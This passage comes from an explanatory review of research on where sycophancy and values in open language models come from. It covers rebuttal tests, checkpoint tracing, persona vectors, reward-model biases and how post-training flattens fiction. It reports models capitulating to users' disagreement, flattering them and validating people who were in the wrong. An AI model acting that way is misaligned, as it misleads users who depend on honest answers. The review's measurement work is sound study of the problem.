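| Social flattery | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

After training on example answers, every model's score was at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Across all nine, the score rose by an average of only 0.3 points.

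The 92% figure understates the effect of preference training on opinions, because a neutral model would already score 50%. Tülu 3's opinion score rose by 19.9 points between the base model and the end of preference training, and 7.2 of those points came from preference training. Olmo 3's largest rise in opinion score, 11.7 points, came after preference training, in a final round of reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers.

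Averages also hide changes in opposite directions. Preference training made Olmo 3 more likely to validate the feelings of Reddit posters who were in the wrong (from 74.0% to 87.6%) but less likely to accept their account of the situation (from 87.7% to 70.5%).

#### What the base-model scores mean

How sycophantic the base models look depends on the measure. They gave way to rebuttals 59% to 78% of the time but scored only 41% to 53% on social flattery. Accepting the user's premise contributed most to the social score. The models did this in 77% to 86% of their coherent answers to doubtful statements. In their coherent answers to general advice questions, they validated the user's feelings 37% to 47% of the time and avoided direct guidance 37% to 59% of the time. Training on example answers raised both rates sharply.

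Only 15% to 48% of the base models' answers on the social benchmark were coherent and relevant, depending on the model and the type of question, and the table's scores cover only those answers. Including every answer would lower the range to between 30% and 38%. The coherent answers may also be unrepresentative, because a model may write coherently about some situations more often than others.

Base models' results on sycophancy tests can be misleading. In one test, models gave one-word verdicts on whether Reddit posters were at fault. The base models of Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 each gave nearly the same verdict to every post. Olmo 3's cleared 99.7% of the posters whom readers had blamed, and SmolLM3's cleared 0.2%, so Olmo 3's high rate is not good evidence of flattery.

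The rebuttal scores have different weaknesses. Finished assistants received the rebuttal as an ordinary message, but base models received a transcript that ended with the label "Revised Answer". That label alone could make a base model more likely to predict a different answer. Half of the rebuttals also came before the question instead of after an answer. The study had no neutral follow-up to measure how often answers would change without a rebuttal.

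The decline in rebuttal scores after training on example answers came entirely from maths. SmolLM3's score fell from 65.6% to 37.0% on maths and rose from 66.1% to 86.0% on medicine. Tülu 3 showed the same pattern, but Olmo 3 improved on maths and not on medicine. A model that can redo a calculation can check the rebuttal, which may explain the difference.

SmolLM3's behaviour is even less consistent across subjects after midtraining, which used questions with written-out reasoning. The model gave way on only 8.2% of maths rebuttals, the lowest rate at any stage, but agreed with 96.1% of users' opinions, the highest. Its social score isn't comparable with the others because it wrote its reasoning into its answers.

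### Following a claim and giving way to doubt

Some of the confusion disappears when researchers distinguish between a user suggesting an answer and a user doubting the model's answer without offering another. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 checkpoints on both, using multiple-choice questions.

They measured how firmly a model holds an answer by its lead over the answer the user suggests:

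lead = log P(model's answer) − log P(suggested answer)

A suggested wrong answer changes a model's answer only if it eliminates the right answer's lead, measured here as the natural log of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. Suppose one model gives the right answer a probability of 60% and the suggested wrong answer 20%, a lead of 1.1, while another gives them 96% and 1%, a lead of 4.6. A suggestion that reduces both leads by 2 changes only the first model's answer. Post-training made the typical lead 2 to 20 times larger, so a post-trained model can appear less sycophantic than its base model simply because it is more certain.

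Every base model followed claims in the prompt, and gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. Post-trained models ranked sources in nearly the same order. But when the user only expressed doubt, the three base models that Yao and colleagues could test mostly kept their correct answers, while every post-trained model gave them up more often than its base did.

This explains much of the apparent conflict with *Don't Blame The Preferences*, where every rebuttal names a wrong answer. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, the Llama 3.1 base model gave way about half the time when the user's second message named an alternative, close to its 59% in the rebuttal test. Base models seem to treat a stated answer as evidence about what comes next in the text, whether or not they tend to please the user.

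### Tracing 741 checkpoints

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 lines of open models through 741 checkpoints, 504 of them from pretraining. The main test used 240 short accounts of things people had done. In one, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy.

The researchers wrote the assistant's verdict themselves, either "wrong" or "acceptable", so that every checkpoint had the same answer to defend. The user then disagreed, expressed doubt or made a neutral remark about having looked at the question again that evening. They measured how much disagreement added to the chance that the model would change its verdict:

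capitulation = P(change after disagreement) − P(change after the neutral remark)

They averaged this over both planted verdicts. The neutral remark is an important control because, at the end of Olmo 3's first pretraining stage, the 7-billion-parameter model changed its verdict 46% of the time after hearing it. Without the control, the test would have counted a lot of instability as sycophancy.

Most model lines yielded before post-training began, though at different points. Olmo 3's capitulation rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, when instruction data entered the mixture. K2-Horizon, another open model, already yielded at its first available checkpoint and showed no clear trend afterward. Apertus, a Swiss model, yielded little until it was trained on example answers, when its capitulation rose from 0.10 to 0.27. Its pretraining text had also contained instruction-style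 material, so such material doesn't always make a model yield before post-training.

The Olmo 3 result suggests that instruction data was the cause but does not prove it. The midtraining mixture also introduced reasoning examples, maths and web pages selected for high quality at about the same time. Huang and Cai acknowledge that they can identify when in training the change happened but not which part of the mixture caused it. The rise also appeared only when they formatted the conversation with plain speaker labels, because early checkpoints failed a comprehension check in the usual chat format.

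#### Which questions a model yields on

Huang and Cai agree with *Don't Blame The Preferences* that preference training usually doesn't create sycophancy. Capitulation typically changed by 0.11 between the base and final models, rising in some cases and falling in others. But they found that post-training largely determines which questions a model capitulates on.

To show this, they used each earlier checkpoint to predict where the finished model would give way. They compared the prediction error with and without the checkpoint's own pattern of yielding:

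I = 1 − (error with the pattern) / (error without it)

Both predictions already included how the checkpoint answered without pressure. A score of 0 means that the checkpoint's pattern of yielding to pressure added nothing to the prediction, and the finished model scores 1. The median score for base models was 0.03. On the moral questions, preference-trained checkpoints scored between 0.85 and 0.98 for the six finished models that the researchers examined most closely.

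Two assistants built on the same base model can therefore have different weaknesses. Hermes 3 and Meta's assistant both started from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base, but in the peanut case, a user's disagreement raised the chance of a changed verdict from 12% to 94% in Hermes 3 and only from 49% to 60% in Meta's assistant. If a quality filter made a base model more likely to yield to users, its effect on a finished assistant would be hard to predict for any particular topic, even if some of the average increase survived later training.

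Post-training preserved more of the base model's pattern when it didn't use example answers. In five versions of Olmo 3 that went directly from the base model to reinforcement learning, the base model predicted the finished model with scores between 0.33 and 0.94.

### Whether polished prose teaches deference

Polite writing often softens disagreement. If a filter favoured it, courteous people would become more prominent among the personas a model learns, and the Assistant might become courteous and then deferential. But people can disagree courteously, as an editor does when turning down a manuscript kindly, and much polished prose is criticism, such as book reviews and court judgments.

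None of these studies varies the politeness, register or amount of fiction in the training text and then measures sycophancy. So far they have linked sycophancy to example dialogues and other instruction material, not to literary prose. In the experiment with moral dilemmas from classic novels, the model's tendency to side with both parties in a dispute hardly changed.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* offers some indirect evidence about prose. The researchers found a direction in each model's internal activity that distinguishes agreeing with a user from disagreeing, then measured how strongly different training texts activated it. These are some of the scores for Olmo 3, where zero is the average for all the training text they sampled:

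| Text | Stage | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems about invented people | Example answers | +0.168 |
| All preference data | Preference training | +0.066 |
| All example answers | Example answers | +0.052 |
| Web pages selected for high quality | Midtraining | −0.076 |
| Ordinary Common Crawl selection | Pretraining | −0.081 |
| Wikipedia | Pretraining | −0.096 |

Wikipedia scored lower than the ordinary web pages, and the high-quality pages scored too close to the ordinary ones to show a difference. If polished exposition taught deference, both should have scored well above the ordinary pages. The comparison isn't a clean test of filtering, because the ordinary pages had already passed through Olmo 3's filters.

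The scores may also measure something other than sycophancy. The top dataset includes a problem about a farmer, Mr. Johnson, weighing his cattle, which contains no flattery. The researchers noticed that high-scoring examples often have named characters and cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun", while low-scoring ones are dry and factual. Novels are full of named characters, so they might score high without teaching a model to flatter. The researchers did not score any collections of fiction.

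The closest evidence on tone comes from post-training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that training models to be warm could make them less accurate and more sycophantic. In their own experiment, a judge model graded a small Llama model's answers for values such as empathy and supportiveness. Training on those grades produced 3 points more inappropriate agreement than training on grades that played down the same values. The researchers had chosen values likely to have this effect, and randomly picked values increased agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. When a judge rewards kindness, a model can apparently learn to favour agreement, but a pretraining filter that selects kind prose doesn't reward the model for pleasing anyone.

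Some measures would also make a merely polite model look sycophantic. The social benchmark counts indirect advice against a model, even if the advice is sound. On its general advice questions, human replies were indirect 19% of the time, compared with 87% to 90% for models trained on example answers. A base model that learned gentle phrasing from polished letters could score as more sycophantic without becoming more likely to endorse a bad plan.

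A filter could more plausibly encourage flattery by removing text in which people disagree. When Reddit posters were in the wrong, human replies validated their feelings 7% of the time. The three base models did so in 5% to 10% of all their answers, perhaps because their training data included many blunt replies. Filters that mark down personal, informal writing may remove some of those replies. However, training on example answers then raised the rate to between 56% and 74%, so even a sizable difference between base models could disappear by the time they became assistants.

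## What later training keeps and removes

Other dispositions could survive post-training better than sycophancy does. Some studies have found traces of pretraining in finished models, but in others, brief later training replaced a model's style or opinions.

### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* looked for persona vectors for evil, sycophancy, rudeness and humour at 17 points in the pretraining of Olmo 3 (7 billion parameters).

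To find the vector for evil, the researchers described a character called Alex who intends to cause harm, then had the model continue a text about what Alex would do in some situation, such as finding a neighbour's lost wallet. They did the same with a harmless Alex. Another language model scored each continuation for coherence and for how well it showed the intended character, and the researchers discarded those with low scores. At any one layer of the network, the model's activity is a long list of numbers. The vector is the difference between two averages of these lists:

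v = (average activity for the evil Alex) − (average activity for the harmless Alex)

The researchers then added the vector back at the same layer while the model answered neutral questions:

h → h + c · μ · v / |v|

Here h is the layer's activity, μ is its typical size in the model under test, and c sets the strength of the push. Activity varies a lot in size across checkpoints, so scaling by μ makes a given c comparable between them. If the push makes the answers more cruel, the direction influences the trait rather than just correlating with it.

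Usable vectors appeared after about 0.22% of pretraining. The evil vector reached its full effect by roughly 12 billion tokens, while the humour vector barely worked even at the end. Vectors from early checkpoints also changed the answers of the fully post-trained assistant. Results for Apertus were broadly similar, but its evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on its assistant.

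The early vectors were rough versions of the later ones. Their cosine similarity to the vectors from the end of pretraining started at about 0.3, where 1 means the same direction and two random directions would score close to 0. Their content also changed, with the evil continuations containing more sadism as pretraining went on.

#### What a surviving vector shows

The researchers' experiments support a narrower claim than their conclusion that "Pretraining sets the persona; post-training only tunes its volume". Adding the cruelty vector shows that the assistant still has a representation of cruelty, but not how cruel the assistant is by default. Any model that can write a cruel character needs such a representation, however kind it usually is. A model trained on courteous letters and one trained on insults might both have a vector for rudeness and still differ in how rude their ordinary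 answers are.

All the Olmo checkpoints also came from a single pretraining run, so the study can't show what a different choice of text would have done. The researchers leave that question to future work.

The early onset suggests that filtering would rarely prevent a vector from forming. If 12 billion tokens are enough to form a vector for evil, a filter would probably have to remove nearly every depiction of cruelty to prevent it. A filter for polished prose would leave many of these depictions in, since cruelty is common in novels. Text selection seems more likely to affect the details, such as whether the model associates evil with greed or sadism.

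In one test, the researchers extracted one vector for evil from narrated scenes and another from dialogue, then used each to steer dialogue. The vector from narration raised the evil score by 25.5 points out of 100, and the one from dialogue raised it by 18.8. The model apparently represents evil in much the same way in stories and in conversation, which would make it easier for a trait learned from fiction to carry over to an assistant.

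Post-training weakened the effect of some vectors. The rudeness vector had less effect after training on example answers, and the evil and sycophancy vectors had less effect after preference training. Sycophancy scores, however, rose with training on example answers and hardly fell afterwards. These results are compatible because steering measures how much adding a vector raises a trait, and an assistant that already flatters people has less room to become more flattering.

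### What reward models inherit

Better evidence that pretraining affects values comes from reward models, also called preference models, which guide reinforcement learning. Developers build a reward model by training an existing language model on people's preferences between answers, so its scores should reflect those people's values. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that the scores also reflect the language model the developers started with.

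The study covered ten leading reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and the others on Meta's Llama. The researchers used 27 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and 27 about the worst thing. For each question, they had each model score every token in its vocabulary as a possible answer. They then compared how the models ranked words that psychologists have sorted into agency (individual goals, as in "success" and "freedom") and communion (relationships, as in "love" and "family").

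Reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher, and communion words lower, than reward models built on Gemma did. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing. If familiarity alone explained the rankings, the Llama models would have ranked agency words higher both times.

The differences were between 0.40 and 0.43 standard deviations, which the researchers call a medium effect. If the rankings follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen Llama ranking would favour agency more than a randomly chosen Gemma ranking about 61% of the time. The difference is easier to see in the ten highest-scoring tokens, which on average included five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma models, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama models. When one developer trained a reward model on each base with the same preference data, the Gemma version gave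 its highest scores to forms of "Love" and the Llama version to forms of "Freedom".

The researchers also used a second list, which sorts moral words into authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. The Gemma models ranked care words higher as answers about the greatest thing and lower as answers about the worst. But they ranked loyalty and sanctity words higher for both, and the Llama models did the same with authority words. The differences in loyalty, sanctity and authority may therefore reflect familiarity with the words more than values.

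#### Tracing the preference back

Christian and colleagues looked for the same split in the language models themselves. They compared the probabilities that a small Llama and a small Gemma gave to the agency and communion words. The split appeared in both the assistant and base versions, so post-training alone can't explain it.

They also turned the difference between two models into a reward. The formula that linked QuRating's selection rule to reinforcement learning gives the model that results from a particular reward. Solving it for the reward instead gives

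reward(answer) = τ · log( P_Llama(answer) / P_Gemma(answer) ) + constant

This is the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. The raw formula can give extreme values to tokens that neither model would produce, so the researchers weighted each log ratio by the average of the two probabilities. They applied this weighted score to 21 pairs of assistants, with Llama models of up to 70 billion parameters and Gemma models of up to 27 billion. On the question about the greatest thing, "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairs, and the gap generally grew with model size.

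#### How much preference data narrows the gap

The researchers then trained their own reward models from a Llama assistant and a Gemma assistant, with identical data and settings. On 77,000 human preferences, the gap between the two stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. They also trained on between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from another collection of preferences, and needed about 100,000 to mitigate the difference.

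Even that much training did not always remove the differences. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both others after 100,000 pairs. A Llama and a Gemma reward model from another research group showed a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs. That group's training method is designed to preserve the original model's ability to write text, and may have preserved its preferences too.

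These results don't show that literary text had an effect. Google and Meta haven't disclosed the full pretraining data for these models, and the models also differ in many other ways. Gemma may have been trained on more novels than Llama, more family blogs, or neither. Reinforcement learning would push an assistant towards answers that score well, but the researchers did not train two assistants with these reward models to see whether they gave different advice.

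### Biases that appear only after tuning

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated the effects of pretraining from those of training on example answers. They trained an earlier Olmo model and Google's T5 each on its own example answers and on the other's, repeating every combination with three random seeds. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate.

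Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models tuned on the same example answers. The researchers measured this with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when groups are tighter and further apart. Grouping the models by pretraining scored 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping them by example answers. Both scores are low, so the groups overlapped a lot. Tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral released by other developers showed the same pattern.

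Pretraining can apparently leave a disposition that shows only once the model has learned to follow instructions, so testing only base models can miss it. One example is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument partly by whether its conclusion is believable. On valid arguments, both base models scored close to zero (0.04 for Olmo and −0.03 for T5). After training on their usual example answers, Olmo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the example answers, most Olmo versions still had negative scores and most T5 versions still had positive ones.

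However, these are habits of reasoning rather than values, and Olmo and T5 differ in design as well as in training text. The researchers also used a tuning method that changes a model less than full training does, which may have helped preserve the original patterns. But the released Llama and Mistral versions had full training, so the method can't be the whole explanation.

### How post-training changes fiction

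Style seems to survive less well. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had four checkpoints of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model continue human-written stories: the base model and the versions saved after training on example answers, after preference training and after reinforcement learning. They used 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 written from prompts by workshop writers, and 100 from StoryStar, a site where anyone can publish. They gave each checkpoint the first 40%, 60%, 80% or 90% of a story and compared its continuation with the author's.

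They used three kinds of measurement. For theme, they measured how far the meaning jumps from each sentence to the next, then divided the standard deviation of the jumps by their average. A writer who dwells on one subject and then changes it abruptly scores high. For feeling, a classifier assigned an emotion to each sentence. For style, another program placed each continuation in a space where similar styles are close together. These are the results for *The New Yorker*:

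| Measure | Human authors | Base model | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of theme | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.081 |
| Sentences showing conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Sentences showing surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral sentences | 29% | 13% | 45% |
| Variation in style between stories (human = 1) | 1 | 6.03 | 0.52 |
| Distance from human style | 0 | 0.25 | 0.52 |

The base model's writing was melodramatic and varied widely in style, while the finished model's was calmer and much more uniform. Sadness and warmth changed less than conflict and surprise. Most of the loss of stylistic variety came with training on example answers, which reduced it from 6.03 to 0.84. The prompt format also changed at that step, since the base model continued a raw story and the later versions received an instruction in a chat.

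Li and colleagues' averages don't support their claim that the finished model ended up further from human writers in its emotions than the base model was. The base model's share of conflict was 27 points above the human share, and the finished model's was about 12 points below it. Their shares of neutral sentences were equally far from the human share. In Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, post-training reduced the combined share of conflict and surprise from 55–68% to 33–39%, closer to the human 41%. So the researchers have less reason to reject the idea that post-training acts like an editor who tones down an excitable draft.

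Their case is stronger on style. Among the human stories, those from *The New Yorker* were far in style from the other two collections, at a distance of up to 0.61. The finished model continued stories from all three collections in almost the same style, with no two sets of continuations more than 0.01 apart.

The study can't show what more literature in pretraining would have done, since all four checkpoints share one pretraining run. But the finished model drifted into its usual style even when the prompt contained most of a *New Yorker* story, so a somewhat larger share of literary prose in pretraining probably wouldn't keep a model in a literary style either. The researchers did not ask readers whether the stories felt flatter.

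#### Elias and the lighthouse

Post-training also influences what the stories are about. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) generated 20,000 stories with four current models and found that 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words. The words include the names Elias, Mara and Elara, along with lighthouses, clockmakers and librarians.

These words are uncommon in published literature and in pretraining data, so selecting literary text for pretraining is very unlikely to have caused the habit. Hamilton and Mimno found the words in preference data that all four models had probably trained on. Stories of this kind are rare even in that data, which suggests that a small amount of preference data can outweigh a vast amount of pretraining text.

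### How example answers set opinions

Stated opinions can also change quickly. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen base models on example answers and checked the models' views at regular intervals. They asked 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

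Training a small Llama model on WildChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots, raised the probability that it would give a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points. The change was nearly complete after 9% of the training. Training on Alpaca, a set of answers written by a language model, raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 1 point and of a supportive answer by 15. The models were picking up the tendencies of the examples, since 72.3% of the relevant WildChat answers were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive. Developers made both sets mainly to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them political views.

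Bhatia and colleagues conclude that the usual preference training then changes these views very little. That is too strong for some of their results, since one method raised support on climate change by 27 points, but most of the changes they report were much smaller. They attribute the limited effect to the preference data, in which the preferred and rejected answers differ mainly in length, tone and writing style and seldom take different positions. When the researchers made pairs of answers that took opposite sides, one method raised support for immigration by 53 points, while another still had no effect.

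*Value Drifts* didn't vary the pretraining text. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reports a similar result for Gemini: most safety-related behaviour seems to come from pretraining and training on example answers together, and little from reinforcement learning. The team doesn't separate the effects of pretraining from those of the example answers, and it cautions against assuming the same result for other models.

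#### Removing a preference that is already there

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how easily later training removes an existing preference. They trained 11 copies of a Llama base model on survey answers typical of Democrats and Republicans, mixed in different proportions. On questions where the two parties' answers differed, the share of Democratic answers ranged from 0% to 99% across the copies. The researchers then trained every copy again on new mixtures.

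A second round of training on example answers could bring all 11 copies back to neutral with a roughly even mix of answers from both sides. Preference training was less effective. An even mix left the copies close to where they had started, and the most partisan ones needed a clear majority of answers from the other side.

Later training that reversed a preference did not entirely remove it. Some copies switched sides over three stages of training. When Liu and colleagues trained them on answers from their original side, these copies changed 62% to 83% of their answers. Copies that had never switched changed only 25% to 28% when trained on the opposite side's answers. A preference that a developer has trained away could therefore return more easily than a new one would form, for example when a customer trains the model further.

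The starting preferences in this experiment came from post-training on multiple-choice answers, not from pretraining. A preference learned from trillions of tokens of varied text might be harder to remove, or too weak to matter.

The researchers also found that a model's preferences can pass to other models through answers that have nothing to do with politics. They had partisan models complete maths problems and other ordinary tasks, then trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models' opinions shifted towards those of the model whose answers they were trained on. Developers often use model-written answers in post-training, so an assistant may get some of its values from another model instead of its own pretraining text.

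### Predicting changes in values

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (2026) tried to predict how post-training text would change a model's values before the model was trained on it. The researchers gave Olmo 3 a set of 43,960 queries that each set two values against each other, such as playfulness and sensitivity to mental health. They used the answers to rank 265 values at each stage of training.

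The largest changes came during training on example answers for ordinary chat and during preference training. The example answers moved safety-related values up the ranking, and preference training moved them back down, though its designers presumably didn't intend this. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers changed little.

The researchers predicted the effect of preference training by comparing the model's internal activity on the preferred and rejected answers, averaging the differences, and measuring how far the average pointed along the direction for each value. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, an earlier short paper by Sun, Conmy and Engels, reports a rank correlation of 0.741 between the predicted and actual changes.

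The method seems to have detected something simpler than 265 separate values. Sun and colleagues found that most of the change came from a single trait, the model's lower willingness to refuse requests. The longer study included a second test with queries that models rarely refuse, and the changes were still somewhat related to refusal. It describes its overall results as "somewhat inconclusive".

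It also found that a text's subject can be a poor guide to its effect. Training on faulty code lowered some safety-related values. A method that compared only the meaning of the texts failed to predict this, while the one based on internal activity had moderate success. The effect of a pretraining filter would be even harder to predict because pretraining text is far more varied.

### Is style easier to overwrite than values?

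Some evidence suggests that later training replaces style more readily than values. The finished Olmo model had lost nearly all the variety of its base model's prose, whereas the preference for love or freedom partly survived training on tens of thousands of human judgments. This difference could arise if the preferred and rejected answers in preference data differ mainly in style, because a model trained on them would then learn a lot about style and little about values.

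But the difference applies mostly to preference training. Training on example answers changed models' opinions on immigration as quickly as it changed their prose, and it could undo a strong partisan preference. The experiments are also hard to compare because they used different models and measures. None tracked both style and values in models that differed only in their pretraining text.

Whether a trait survives post-training may depend more on how often post-training deals with it than on whether it is a style or a value. Conversations about politics are common in example answers, and every answer has a style, but very few people ask an assistant to name the greatest thing ever in one word. The persona selection account predicts this pattern. The effects in *Alignment Pretraining* also outlasted post-training, and they concerned dilemmas for an AI that seldom come up in ordinary conversations.

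On this view, post-training would remove most of the effect that filtering for polished prose has on a model's own style. If the filter also changed the model's values, the change would last longest on questions that the developer's examples don't cover. Christian and colleagues' method would be a good way to look for such changes before and after post-training, because it works on base models and needs only one-word answers.
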